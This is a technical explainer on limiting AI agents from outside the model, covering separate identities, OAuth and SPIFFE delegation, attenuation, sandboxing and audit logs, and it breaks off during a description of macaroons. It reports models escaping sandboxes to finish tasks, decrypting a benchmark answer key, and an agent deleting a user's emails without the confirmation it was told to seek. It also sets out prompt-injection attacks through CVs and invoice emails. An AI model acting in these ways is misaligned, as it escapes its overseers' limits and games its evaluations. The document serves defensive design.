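# Identity, traceability, tool limits and sandboxing for AI agents: how each bounds what an agent can do

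## What it means to limit an agent from outside the model

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through tools and reading the results. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Many agents work with the credentials of a person or company, which are the passwords, keys or signed tokens that prove identity to other systems or carry permission to use them. The agents' mistakes therefore affect real accounts and files. Developers can lower the risk by training the model better. They can also set limits outside the model that hold whatever it produces, by giving the agent its own identity, restricting its tools, running its code in a sandbox and recording its actions.

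### The loop, the tools and the credentials

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs, which is typical of agents. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

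The model only produces text. Other software opens the mailbox or writes the file, so a separate component, called an enforcement point, can allow or refuse the action before it happens. The model doesn't need to see the credential, because the harness or the tool can attach it after the model requests the call.

Developers once had to build a separate connector for each data source. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to replace these connectors with one standard. According to the project's July 2026 release post, its main software kits were downloaded nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under MCP, servers offer the tools, and the application that the user runs (the host) opens a separate client for each server. The client asks its server for a list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and input format. The model picks a tool,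 the client sends the call, the server performs it, and the result goes back into the prompt.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policy and consent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one, and requires servers to validate inputs and control access. But a specification cannot enforce its own requirements. A badly built server may ignore them, and the harness may not provide the missing protection. In Codex, as Bolin described it, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

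### An assistant that handles invoices

Consider a company whose accounts manager sets up an agent to deal with invoices. The assistant reads the invoices that arrive in a shared mailbox, enters their totals in a ledger and emails a summary to one named person, the finance director. The quickest way to get it running is to hand it the manager's own login. With that login, and a shell on the manager's computer, it could also:

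- read everything in the manager's personal mailbox, including salaries, contracts and the password-reset links that other services send there
- email anyone, inside or outside the company, in the manager's name and with any attachment
- delete messages from the shared mailbox
- alter or erase old ledger entries, change a supplier's bank details, and approve payments if the manager may approve them
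- open, copy or overwrite every file the manager can open
- run programs and send data to any address on the internet
- give other people access to the same systems.

The task requires the agent to read one mailbox, add entries to one ledger and send mail to one address. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines authority as the whole range of resources that a principal (a person, an agent or a service) may access and effects it may produce. It defines a grant as the delegation of part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. The manager who shares a login has delegated all of their authority without conditions.

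### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into three categories. One is misuse by the user, through malice or carelessness, as when the accounts manager tells the assistant to skip a tedious check or runs a destructive command without understanding it. Another is misbehaviour by the model, meaning a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and work out which benchmark they were taking and decrypt its answer key. Better models don't clearly reduce this risk, because they make fewer plain errors but also find more ways around restrictions, including ways nobody had thought to forbid.

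Outside attackers make up the remaining category. Some attack the software around the model in conventional ways. Others use prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it in order to make the agent follow their instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV that a recruiter's model will score. David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A database engine can keep commands apart from data, and programmers largely fixed SQL injection, an older attack, by making it do so. A language model receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Training can teach it to give less weight to instructions inside documents, but it has no hard boundary between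 instructions and data to enforce, and David C thinks the problem may never be completely fixed.

An invoice mailbox is an obvious target for prompt injection because it exists to receive documents from outsiders. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Later that month, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, described an invoice-fraud campaign with prompt injection aimed at email agents.

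A successful injection turns an agent into a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for their own ends. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there. The permission check worked correctly, but the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for which file.

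The invoice assistant is in a similar position. Its authority comes from the manager, but anyone who knows the mailbox address can supply some of the text that steers it. Hardy's compiler could be repaired, whereas David C calls language models "inherently confusable". David C draws the practical rule that the worst case of an injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

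### Shaping what a model tends to do, bounding what it can do

Training, standing instructions and classifiers (models that flag suspicious text or actions) all change how likely an agent is to do harm, but none of them makes harm impossible. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken, succeeded on roughly 0.1% of single attempts in a prompt-injection benchmark from the firm Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts and adapted each one to what had happened before, the success rate rose to 5–6%. Those are good results for the model, but an attacker who can write to a shared mailbox can send 100 messages. Classifiers look for instructions that depart from what the user intends, so they have nothing to detect when a deceived employee pastes in the attacker's text, as happened in one of Anthropic's own exercises. Asking a person to approve each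 action also lets some harmful actions through, because attention lapses.

A bound, by contrast, holds regardless of what the model reads. If the assistant's mail tool accepts only the finance director's address, no wording in an invoice can make it send a message elsewhere. In the harness that *L3M* (2026) describes for agents that extend their own abilities, text can change what the model attempts but not what the harness permits. In *Conflux* (2026), a defence against agents gaining privileges they shouldn't have, the model's judgement may select a proposal but "cannot widen authority".

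A simple inequality relates the two approaches. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails or falls to an attacker during a task, and let *D* be its blast radius, the most damage it could do in that event. Then

expected damage ≤ *p* × *D*.

Training and classifiers lower *p*, while limits from outside the model lower *D*. Anthropic thinks *p* has fallen steadily while *D* keeps growing, because companies give more capable agents more access. Lowering *D* also matters because nobody can measure *p* for attacks that haven't been invented yet, and a patient attacker can raise it. The cautious approach is to set *p* to 1 and look at what remains.

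Training still matters because bounds can't prevent errors within the actions they permit. A ledger tool that accepts new entries can't determine whether the total on a scanned invoice was 1,400 or 14,000. The accuracy of the entry depends on the model's reading and judgement.

### The hijacked-agent test

A designer can test any agent by setting *p* to 1 and assuming that an attacker controls every word the model produces. The agent must still be unable to exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. A credential stolen from it must not work anywhere else, and its actions must leave a trail back to whoever authorised them. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) call this the untrusted-model property in *Delegation Without Trust*. *L3M* also assumes that the attack succeeds and the model does whatever the hostile text says.

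The invoice assistant fails if it has the manager's login, because the manager has then delegated everything on the list above and a hijacker inherits it all. It can pass if it has authority over only one mailbox, one ledger and one recipient. Even then, a hijacked assistant could enter false totals, leave out invoices or send the finance director a misleading summary, and the company might overpay someone as a result. *L3M* acknowledges that confinement limits the damage from a hijack without preventing the hijack, and that the harness enforces the limits a person chose even if the person chose badly.

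A stricter rule, which David C relays from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Taken literally, this rules out the invoice assistant, because strangers may not write to the ledger and so an agent that has just read a stranger's email may not either. *Conflux* enforces something close to this, allowing an action only when every principal who influenced it has the right to take it, and acknowledges that its caution can block legitimate tasks. A compromise is to have one model read the mail and pass only a supplier name and an amount to a separate component that can write to the ledger. The amount may still be false, but the text of the email never reaches that component.

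Dantuluri and Sundi tried to measure how much difference narrow authority makes. They simulated an environment with 8,100 possible actions and generated 2,000 random cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent, an agent that has been given part of another agent's task. When the sub-agent held the same broad credential as its parent, it could reach all 8,100 actions in every case. When an enforcement point outside the model checked each call against a narrowed credential, the sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average. The size of that gap is weak evidence of the benefit, since the simulation gave the broad credential access to everything from the start, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells this kind of protection. Counting actions also treats reading a calendar and making a payment as equal. The more useful result is that a sub-agent's reach depends on its task when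 its authority is narrow, but grows with every system the company connects when it shares its parent's credential.

Dantuluri and Sundi's test shifts trust to the enforcement points, which they assume work correctly, and to the identity of the agent's software, which they assume nobody can fake. When they dropped the second assumption and let an attacker present the victim's identity, the stolen credential worked.

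### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, two of which apply directly to limiting an agent from outside the model. Least privilege means that each program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also means that designers should distrust shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, because permissions change.

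A related principle on the same list is to refuse actions by default and allow only those that are listed. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to allow a needed action, the system refuses it and a user soon complains. In a system that allows actions by default, no one notices a missing prohibition until the dangerous action does harm.

Zhou and Zhang argue that agents make the two main rules, least privilege and complete mediation, harder to follow. In conventional software, the code fixes the sequence of calls, so a reviewer can read off the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it runs. The invoice assistant might extract the figures from a scanned invoice on the company's own machine, or it might upload the scan to an online converter, which discloses the invoice to another firm. Both routes produce the same total,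 so the least privilege for the task depends on a plan that doesn't exist when the manager sets the permissions. Complete mediation is also harder, because one call can trigger further effects in other services, some of them delayed. If the finance director leaves the company on Thursday, a summary that was permitted when the assistant queued it on Wednesday needs to be checked again before it goes out.

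### What each of the four techniques bounds

Giving an agent its own identity limits whose authority it can use, because the agent signs in as itself and gets only the access the company has granted it. Tool limits restrict which operations it can request and with which inputs. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent's code can reach. Traceability is the ability to link an effect to the agent, the instruction and the person behind it, which limits how long a harmful action can go unnoticed or unexplained.

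The techniques overlap, but none can replace the others. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the sandbox's edge, points out that isolation limits where an agent can have effects but not what it does with the access it has. If a sandbox lets the assistant reach the company's mail server, the assistant can send mail to anyone unless a tool limit or the server restricts the recipients.

Identity, tool limits and sandboxing can stop an action before it happens, but a record cannot. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed systems that reliably record a breach rather than prevent it, and compared them to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but the damage will show. They doubted that the idea carried over to computers, where a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever intruder can undo the traces. With agents, even an intact log can fail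 to reveal an attack. Anthropic notes that once a hostile document has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call like any other.

Records are still useful. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an injection, so a run of failed tool calls may expose them while there is time to act. Records can also deter misuse, though mainly by people who expect to be identified, such as an employee tempted to use the assistant to read a colleague's mail. They will hardly deter a stranger writing from a throwaway address. If the assistant sends the month's invoices to the wrong person, the company can check the log to see whom to ask to delete them.

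## Giving each agent its own identity

The company can give the invoice assistant access to the mailbox and the ledger in three ways. The accounts manager can lend it a personal login. The IT department can put it on a service account (an account that belongs to software, not to a person) that several other agents already use. Or the company can register the assistant as a user in its own right. All three work, but they differ when someone wants to narrow the assistant's access, shut it off or find out what it did.

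| Arrangement | Restricting the agent | Revoking its access | Attributing its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's login | Restricts the person too | Locks the person out | Points to the person, whoever acted |
| A shared service account | Must leave room for every agent on the account | Stops every agent on the account | Points to the group |
| An identity of its own | Can follow the agent's task | Stops this agent alone | Points to this agent |

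### Borrowed, shared and separate accounts

According to *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lending an agent a login is already a common way to connect it. This undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that someone who took an action can't credibly deny it, which matters most for payments and health records. If the ledger shows that the manager changed a supplier's bank details, the manager can plausibly blame the assistant, and nobody can tell from the log which of them did it. The same confusion arises without a shared password when a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop, because the agent's commands run under the developer's account.

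A shared service account separates software from people but not one agent from another. If agent *i* needs the set of permissions *Pᵢ*, an account that serves *n* agents must hold all of them:

*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Pₙ*.

Agents that share an account all get every permission the account has. If one of them needs permission to pay suppliers, an invoice assistant on the same account gets it too. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team that, short of time, puts a procurement agent on an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the agent's delegated limits, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered supplier bank details. They have chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, but none of these alone shows clearly what happened.

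Bradshaw's case is hypothetical, but the shortcut in it is common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for programs.

A separate identity allows a company to narrow an agent's access but doesn't guarantee it, since a careless administrator can give the new account everything the manager has. It is also another account that someone must look after. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. If nobody closes an agent's account when the project ends, attackers have one more way in. Separate identities therefore work only if the company also names an owner for each one and removes it on time.

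### Issuing an identity to a running agent

The quickest way to give a new account access is to paste a long-lived key into a configuration file. Such a key is a bearer credential, which means it works for anyone who has it. NIST warns that a key therefore doesn't prove identity, and that these keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

A safer method combines two established standards, SPIFFE and OAuth, so that the agent has nothing to store in advance. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) defines identities for workloads, or running programs, and SPIRE is software that issues those identities. OAuth lets one program obtain limited access to another. For the invoice assistant, the process has four steps.

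1. **Attestation.** An administrator first registers what the assistant should look like from outside: the machines it may run on, the system account it runs under and the packaged software image it starts from. When the assistant starts, it asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity, without presenting a password. The component asks the operating system which process is calling and compares the answer with the registered description. The machine has already proved its own identity to a central SPIRE server, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.

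2. **A short-lived certificate.** If the description matches, the server signs a certificate that ties the assistant's name to a public key. The matching private key stays on the machine. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and the software renews them automatically. To retire the assistant, an administrator deletes its registration and the last certificate soon runs out.

3. **A token for one service.** The certificate establishes who the assistant is but grants it nothing. The assistant uses it to sign in to the company's authorization server and asks for access to the ledger. The server returns an access token, a signed statement that names the assistant, the permitted operations (the scope), the expiry time and the one service that should accept it (the audience). The mail server will reject a token whose audience is the ledger. OAuth 2.1, still a draft, gathers OAuth 2.0 and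 later security improvements into one specification.

4. **Binding the token to its holder.** The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the assistant's certificate or key into the token, and the ledger accepts the token only from a caller that can prove it holds the matching private key.

The last step can use either mutual TLS or Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). With mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, and the ledger compares the caller's certificate with the fingerprint in the token. When SPIRE renews the certificate, the fingerprint no longer matches, so the assistant has to fetch a new token. Mutual TLS is also awkward where a company's network equipment ends the encrypted connection before it reaches the ledger. DPoP avoids this problem because the assistant sends a short signed proof inside each request. The proof includes the request's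 method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so DPoP can't detect a change to the invoice total on the way.

The ledger should accept a call only if all of these hold:

valid signature ∧ time now < expiry ∧ audience = ledger ∧ operation ∈ scope ∧ caller's fingerprint = fingerprint in token ∧ caller proves possession of the private key.

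A bearer token lacks the last two conditions, so someone who copies a one-hour bearer token from a log can use it until it expires. A copied bound token is useless without the key. But an attacker who has hijacked the assistant doesn't need to copy a token, because the assistant will make the call with its own key and every condition will hold.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may run for only minutes and act for several principals within one task. Short-lived credentials suit that pattern, and companies can use them without waiting for new standards. NIST considers tightly scoped tokens for a single audience feasible today. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

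### What MCP and Agent Cards add

The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth for the connection between an agent's client and a tool server. Since the June 2025 revision of its specification, a protected server has relied on a separate authorization server to issue tokens. If a client calls without a token, the tool server refuses the request and directs the client to the right authorization server. The client then requests a token that names the tool server as its audience. The tool server must reject tokens issued for any other audience, and it must not forward the client's token to another service. The ban on forwarding prevents a kind of confused deputy problem, in which the other service accepts a token that wasn't issued for it.

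These rules apply to servers reached over the web, and even there authorization is optional. A tool server that runs as a local process gets its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a stored key. OAuth identifies the client application and, usually, the user who approved access, so if the manager runs three agents inside one application, they may all present the same identity to the ledger. Otsuka and colleagues rate MCP as a partial answer because it leaves identity out of scope by design.

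Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google started, connects agents to each other. An agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file with the agent's name, provider, address, skills and accepted sign-in methods. If a supplier offered an agent that answers billing queries, the invoice assistant could read that agent's card to learn where to send a question and which credential to use. The operator can sign the card so a reader can detect changes and check who issued it.

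A signed agent card can still contain false claims. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by the security firm Trustwave SpiderLabs in which a malicious agent could win most of the tasks on offer by misrepresenting its abilities on its card, without impersonating anyone. A2A leaves identity and authorization decisions to other protocols, so a company still needs its own rules about which providers to trust.

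### What the identity names

"The invoice assistant" can refer to a model, to a particular configuration of that model, to one running copy of it, or to something that acts for the accounts manager. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish these meanings because different credentials apply to each.

The model is the trained artifact. Two companies that run the same weights have the same model, even if one uses it to read invoices and the other to write advertisements. A model card, a developer's description of a model, does not prove cryptographically that a given service runs that model. The configuration consists of the standing instructions, tools and credentials, which can all change. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses in the configuration. SPIFFE identifies the running copy, and one configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. A grant, such as an OAuth token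 that records whom the agent acts for, links the agent to a person.

Each kind of identity serves a different need. A developer who discovers a fault in a model has to find every agent that uses it. A company that finds a mistake in its agents' instructions has to find every copy with that configuration, while a security team wants to stop a hijacked copy and leave the rest running. A supplier who has lost money needs a person or an organisation to hold responsible, because agents have no legal personhood. SpruceID, a digital identity company, argues for tying each agent's identifier to the organisation that owns the agent and, through the chain of delegation, to a responsible legal person.

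*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the system available to whoever deals with it. The paper compares this to an aircraft serial number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to what is known about others of its type. With an ID, a user could check whether the system has a safety certification, an investigator could find out whom to question after an incident, and someone who notices a malfunction would know whom to ask to shut the system down. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most worthwhile where systems can have large effects, for instance when they make payments or contact people. Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal identity.

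An aircraft keeps its serial number because it remains one physical object. An agent gives an ID much less to hold on to:

- **Copying.** If someone duplicates the assistant together with its private key, both copies can sign as the original and nobody can tell them apart. Hardware that refuses to export the key prevents this, but it ties the identity to a machine.
- **Restarts.** A restarted assistant can receive a fresh certificate with the old name even though it has lost its working memory. The name then continues while much of what shaped the agent's behaviour is gone.
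- **Changed prompts.** The company can rewrite the assistant's instructions, or its supplier can replace the model behind the service, without changing anything that SPIRE checks. An administrator could include a hash of the instructions in the identity record and issue a new version whenever it changes. This would catch an edited file but not a prompt injection, which arrives as ordinary input.

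Some respondents to NIST want an agent to keep one identity while its permissions change. SpruceID, for example, favours a stable identity for audits, with permissions issued for one task and a limited time. astral100 (2026) argues nearly the opposite in *Re*, that an agent's identity is in effect what it has authority to do. On this view, an assistant that can only read a mailbox and one that can also send mail are different entities, even if they share a model and an identifier. SpruceID's approach is easier to use for a company's own records, because investigators can follow one name as its permissions change. An outsider deciding whether to deal with an agent also needs to know its current permissions.

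### NIST's project

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The concept paper consists largely of questions. Which metadata does an agent's identity need, and should that metadata stay fixed or change with each task? Should the identity be tied to particular hardware? How does an administrator issue, renew and revoke an agent's keys? How can anyone establish least privilege for an agent whose actions they can't fully predict?

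The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, along with OpenID Connect, which adds sign-in to OAuth, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. With SCIM, a company with hundreds of agents can close an agent's accounts in other systems by making one change in a central registry. Booth and colleagues plan to end with a practice guide that details a working example. They limit the first effort to agents inside organisations, where administrators have more control and visibility, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

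The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). One came from the password-manager company 1Password, which sees agent identity as a set of problems, including attestation, enrolment and authentication, that need separate answers (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026, *NIST and AI agents*). The Better Identity Coalition wanted any discussion of agent security to start with identity, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of the coalition's comments to NIST on agentic AI.

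NIST has since published guidance in pieces. *Back to the Future*, published in August, drew on the comments, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. By mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments and a resource hub. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The NCCoE takes feedback on a rolling basis, and in a November talk Galluzzo still described the demonstration as planned.

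*US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, August 2026) reports that, according to the official Doug Cossa, the US government too had no unified system across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents.

### Enterprise standards or decentralised identifiers

A company can vouch for its own agents, but the invoice assistant may also have to deal with a supplier's agent, and neither company runs the other's directory. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are meant for such cases. The holder generates a pair of keys and creates an identifier linked to a public document that contains the public key. Anyone can look up the document and ask the holder to prove control of the private key by signing a fresh number. Verifiable credentials are statements about the holder signed by an issuer, such as an employer or a certification body.

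astral100's response to NIST makes the practical case for DIDs. Its primary author, Astral, is itself an AI agent on the AT Protocol, the technology beneath the social network Bluesky, where more than 40 autonomous agents already had persistent identities. An agent there can move to another hosting provider and keep its identifier and data. A community scheme also ties agents to their operators. The agent publishes a record that names its operator, the operator publishes a matching one, and outsiders trust the claim only if both exist. Either side can end the link by deleting its record.

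Xu and colleagues also argue that a central sign-in service may become a bottleneck when very large numbers of agents authenticate at once, and that ordinary credentials describe an agent only as it was at the time of issue. Their system, AgentDID, registers each agent's identifier on a blockchain. When an agent and another party make contact, the other party challenges the agent to give evidence of its current context and workload. In tests on an Ethereum test network, delays were in the range of seconds and fees were below one dollar. Such fees are small for an agent that lasts a year, but they add up for a company that starts thousands of short-lived copies a day if each copy needs its own registration.

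One argument for extending enterprise standards to agents is that companies already use them and have staff directories, authorization servers and people whose job is to close accounts. NIST holds that most failures with agents so far repeat old mistakes that have known remedies, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire. Otsuka and colleagues instead want identity infrastructure for agents designed from first principles, because agents lack the stable body and legal standing that human identity systems assume. Yet in their own survey of standards, they rate SPIFFE as ready for production and find the serious gaps in delegation across several agents and in governance. These findings support extending the existing standards where they fall short more than replacing the parts that work.

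How far to extend existing standards is still in dispute. Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) describes two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other, from Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A third effort, the AI Identity Management System, describes how existing standards fit together. In April, Otsuka and colleagues described it as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, has since taken it on.

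For the invoice assistant, the enterprise standards are the better choice because the company controls both the agent and the ledger, and it needs one office that can shut the agent off. DIDs are more useful between strangers, but they have limits. A DID shows that the same key holder has returned, but not that the holder is honest, and a dishonest operator can abandon one identifier and create another. Although DIDs are decentralised, outsiders still have to trust whoever issued the credentials, and AgentDID's security analysis assumes that the issuer behaves correctly. astral100 suggests that an agent might use both, with OAuth inside its company and a DID outside it.

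Consumer agents do not yet fit either arrangement well. A shop has little control over the agents its customers send and may not be able to tell an agent from a person, especially if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as early.

### Where identity stops helping

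In February 2026, according to astral100, an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Meta's director of AI alignment, who had told it to confirm before acting. The agent had lost that instruction when it condensed its history to save space, and it had full permission to use the mailbox. A separate identity would have made the log clearer, but it would have prevented the deletion only if it had come with narrower permissions. Identifying the agent that sends a request to a mail server doesn't establish whether the owner wants the messages deleted, and neither do AgentDID's checks on an agent's current state.

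Issuing credentials also depends on attestation. If an administrator registers the assistant as "any program under this system account", every program under that account can obtain the assistant's certificate. That may include code the assistant runs in its own environment, even code an attacker has persuaded it to run. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the keys in the harness, outside the environment where the agent executes commands. Laptops are harder to secure than cloud servers because an agent on a laptop often runs under the same account as the user's other programs. Someone who controls the operating system can also give SPIRE false answers and obtain the assistant's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi's protection failed in this case.

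An agent with its own identity may still find and use someone else's credentials. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any longer, and use them to gain more access. Suppose the invoice assistant finds the manager's password in an old email and signs in with it. The ledger will apply the manager's permissions and record the manager's name, as if the assistant had no identity of its own. Binding helps because neither an agent nor a thief who finds a bound token can use it, but passwords and ordinary API keys have no such protection. Agents can also ask users for credentials. MCP's elicitation feature lets a request for more information reach the user in the middle of a task, though the specification warns against using it for sensitive information. A user who types in a password anyway is again lending the agent a login.

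Identification can also reduce privacy. If a person's shopping agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a bank, the three can combine their records and learn things that none of them knew alone. On the AT Protocol, an agent's posts and other actions are signed and public, so anyone can audit them or use them to compile a profile. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues recognised that identifiers and monitoring could threaten privacy and concentrate power. An operator can lower the risk by giving the agent a different identifier for each service and keeping the list that connects them, an approach OpenID Connect already supports for people. Investigators could then ask the operator who was behind an action, without every service knowing in advance. The drawbacks are that the agent can't carry a good record from one service to the next, and that the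 operator who holds the list can see everything the agent does.

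## Passing limited authority from person to agent to sub-agent

An identity shows which agent is calling, but not what it may do or on whose behalf. The invoice assistant works for the accounts manager and may start a separate sub-agent for each invoice. Authority then passes from the manager to the assistant and from the assistant to each sub-agent. If the assistant hands over its own credential, a sub-agent that only needs to enter one supplier's invoice can do everything the assistant can.

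### Acting for someone or as someone

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard published in 2020 as RFC 8693, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If the assistant impersonates the manager, its token identifies only the manager, so the ledger can't distinguish the two. If the manager delegates to the assistant, the token names both the assistant and the manager whose rights it is using. Either kind of token can be narrow in scope and short-lived, but only delegation lets the ledger apply a rule such as "software may add entries but not approve payments". *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires agents to act only under a user's delegation and never to impersonate users.

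To obtain a delegated token, the assistant sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the manager, and an actor token, which represents itself. It also specifies the service and scope it requests. The server checks the tokens against its policy and returns a new one that identifies the manager in the "sub" (subject) field and the assistant in the "act" (actor) field. If a sub-agent later exchanges that token for its own, the server can nest the "act" fields, so that the outer one identifies the sub-agent and the inner one identifies the assistant.

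The actor token is optional, and a request without one can produce only an impersonation token. The standard doesn't require the server to make the new token narrower than the old one. Under the standard, earlier actors in the chain are listed for information only, and a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. A ledger that follows this rule can't refuse the sub-agent because a distrusted assistant appears in its history, so the authorization server has to stop such a token from being issued, or withdraw it. Existing specifications also don't agree on how to record actors across different kinds of token. McGuinness (2026) tries to fill this gap with a draft called *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

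### A grant that the user signs

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding agents to OpenID Connect using three tokens. The user's ID token is the ordinary proof of who has signed in. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two (for example by their hashes) and can set out the agent's scope. It should also have an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation. A service that receives these tokens can verify that it is dealing with an agent, which person the agent represents and what that person has allowed.

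South and colleagues give the example of a physician's diagnostic agent that logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as having a physician's full abilities and sends it a record that includes a video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the data. If the agent's credentials had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

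South and colleagues separate task scoping ("enter this invoice") from resource scoping ("this scan, this ledger"). They would enforce limits on resources, because ordinary software can check a list of files or addresses without interpreting anything. Users could still state their wishes in plain language, and a model would translate them into a formal policy for the user to correct and approve. South and colleagues leave the reliability of that translation to future work.

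### Authority may only shrink

Let *A*(0) be the manager's authority, *A*(1) the assistant's and *A*(2) the sub-agent's. The rule of attenuation is that, at every handover,

*A*(*n*+1) ⊆ *A*(*n*).

However long the chain grows, no agent in it can then do anything that the manager couldn't. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a scope as four sets: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *T*, permitted classes of data *D* and prohibited combinations of actions *X*. When one scope passes through another, the result is

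(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

A permission applies only if both scopes include it, while a prohibition in either scope applies. Scopes include prohibitions because two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A sub-agent might reasonably read contracts or send external mail, but the company may not want one agent to do both in the same session.

Attenuation sets only an upper limit on the authority an agent can pass to each sub-agent. An assistant that passes on everything it has still obeys the rule, because every set is a subset of itself. The rule also doesn't limit the total across sub-agents. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its grant, but together they can buy two. Credentials that each agent carries separately can't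 prevent this, so the system must keep a shared count and reserve the item in a single indivisible step before either agent orders it.

### How macaroons enforce the rule

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced a credential called a macaroon in their 2014 paper *Macaroons*. Its holder can add restrictions, which the paper calls caveats, but can't remove them. Macaroons use HMAC, which hashes a message with a secret key to produce a short value. Without the key nobody can feasibly compute the right value, and the value doesn't reveal the key.

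The ledger keeps a secret root key *K*. It gives each macaroon a public identifier, *id*, and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*).

Each caveat *c*ᵢ then extends the chain, with the previous value serving as the key:

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the readable text of the caveats and only the last value in the chain.

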